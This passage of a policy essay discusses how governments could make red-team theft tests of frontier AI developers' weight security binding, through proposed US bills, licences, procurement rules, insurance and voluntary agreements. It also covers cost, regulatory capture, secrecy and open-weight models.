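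Several bills would go further. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The suspension power seems meant for emergencies, so it isn't clear that losing a mock attack would trigger it.

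The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, and would fine those that refused for each day they did not comply. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that developers would have to hand over their weights on request. The department would then hold another copy that could be stolen, and would need to protect it at least as well as the developer did.

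A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before companies could deploy other advanced systems. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Senator Maria Cantwell's milder October framework calls for audits before release and continuous testing by government and independent experts (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

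Developers now ask for some regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require AI companies to secure the systems they control. OpenAI's June blueprint would require federal evaluation of the most capable models but wouldn't let the evaluators block a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and he wants independent evaluators to work inside companies with "employee-like access". Evaluators with that much access could find many weaknesses, but they would still need permission to attack.

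Trump opposes binding rules, so Congress might have to override a veto to pass them. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a law against the theft of model weights might attract enough Republicans, because nobody in Congress wants China to have American models. He suggests that such a law could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models.

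### Four ways to make a test binding

A licence would give the test the most force, but Congress would have to decide which activities require one. Many of the American proposals focus on releasing a model, but its weights can be stolen before then. If red teamers steal a marker file stored beside an unreleased model, blocking the release leaves the real weights just as exposed. A licence meant to prevent theft should therefore cover possession of a dangerous model's weights, and perhaps the training of its successor. If a developer failed the test, the regulator could then order it to move the weights to a more isolated system, or to postpone its next training run until it had passed a second test.

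A procurement condition would be easier to introduce. The government would buy AI only from developers that had passed the test, and Mitch and colleagues think the White House budget office could set this up through policy guidance and existing purchasing rules. But a developer could avoid the condition by not selling to the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on quickly bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million. Even if all of that had gone to one developer, it would only have matched the cost of the hypothetical security measure.

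The government would also have to be willing to go without the best models. A similar programme for cloud computing fell so far behind on approvals that some agencies used unapproved services. Agencies might do the same with AI if the leading developer failed its test and a weaker competitor passed.

If AI developers had to insure against the harm from stolen weights, insurers might demand a mock attack before setting a price, or charge less to developers that did well in one. Each American nuclear plant already has to carry $500 million of liability insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that.

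In the invented example above, a theft would cost outsiders $20 billion, and a $200 million measure would make it five percentage points less likely. If the developer were liable for all of the outsiders' losses, the measure would cut a fair insurance premium by $1 billion and so pay for itself. But victims would have to prove that an attack had used the stolen model. If they could recover only a tenth of their losses, the premium would fall by $100 million. Adding the $50 million that the developer would save on its own losses brings the total to $150 million, still less than the measure costs. Insurers would also struggle to price a theft that nobody may ever discover.

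A voluntary agreement could start soonest and could still be useful. Companies could sign contracts that let a common testing body attack them, publish the result and expel members that didn't fix the problems it found. But a company could leave when the test became expensive. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow, and asked for compulsory independent audits.

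Voluntary tests could still help prepare for compulsory ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the audits and procurement condition in OpenAI's June blueprint depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. If Congress made attack tests compulsory now, it might get weak tests from unqualified teams. A few years of voluntary trials could produce better testers, provided that the law set an end date for the trials.

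### Cost, capture and secrecy

The tests themselves would be cheap for the largest developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the Frontier Act, estimates that the bill's top tier contains roughly five companies. If each company had four tests a year at $1 million per test, as in the worked example, the total would be $20 million a year, which the companies could pay through fees.

Better security costs much more and also causes delays. Amodei says Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how well it follows its developers' intentions). A company that does this alone loses time to its competitors. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage, at least against the competitors it covers.

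Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to prevent. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private companies and that most people able to evaluate advanced models work for the companies that build them. An examiner who hopes for a job at a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it. This is a bigger problem for judging a model's behaviour than for testing a network, because banks' testers and government hackers already have many of the skills needed to test a network.

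A regulator could also abuse its power over companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. A government that could suspend a developer after a secret test might threaten to do so because it disliked the company's politics. Published rules and a right of appeal would help. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate negotiations over a proposal that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

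The dispute over Executive Order 14409 shows how far secrecy can undermine such protections. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but wants the thresholds and deadlines published. She notes that export controls on encryption long used published limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework.

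Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy on the grounds that early access may teach the government about new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the methods, but not to hide who must take the test or what happens to a developer that fails.

### Small developers, foreign developers and public weights

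Strict rules could make it harder for new companies to compete, because a large developer can spread the cost of a secure data centre over many more customers. The Frontier Act deals with this through tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to publish information and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual audit. In the top tier, where those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, companies would have to hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment.

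Tiers based on money make sense for paperwork requirements but less sense for security against theft. If a small company trains a model as dangerous as a large competitor's, a thief will prefer to steal from the small one. A better concession would be to let small developers keep their weights in a data centre whose owner had already passed the test. They would still have to protect their staff accounts, but they wouldn't need to build a secure data centre themselves.

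An American licence wouldn't bind a Chinese developer working in China. Mitch and colleagues raise the concern that strict security could slow American companies while foreign competitors face no such rules. This concern is weaker for security than for most regulation, because a foreign competitor could catch up by stealing an American model. A country could apply its rules to any company that sells there, as the EU does. But it could hardly stage a mock attack on a data centre abroad without the host government's permission, so it might have to rely on documents or bar the company from its market.

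If a developer publishes its model's weights, an attack test would make sense only before publication, because afterward anyone can download them. If the law required strong security for a dangerous model but let the developer publish it, a company could avoid the cost of security by publishing the weights. The regulator would therefore have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish before it could sensibly require anyone to guard them, and that decision is much more contentious than how to run a test.

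Open models also limit the value of passing the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that they trail the best closed models by four to six months in hacking. If so, keeping a closed model's weights secret may keep others from getting similar hacking skills for only about that long. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the model can find. A regulator would have to weigh that benefit against the cost of a secure data centre that takes years to build.
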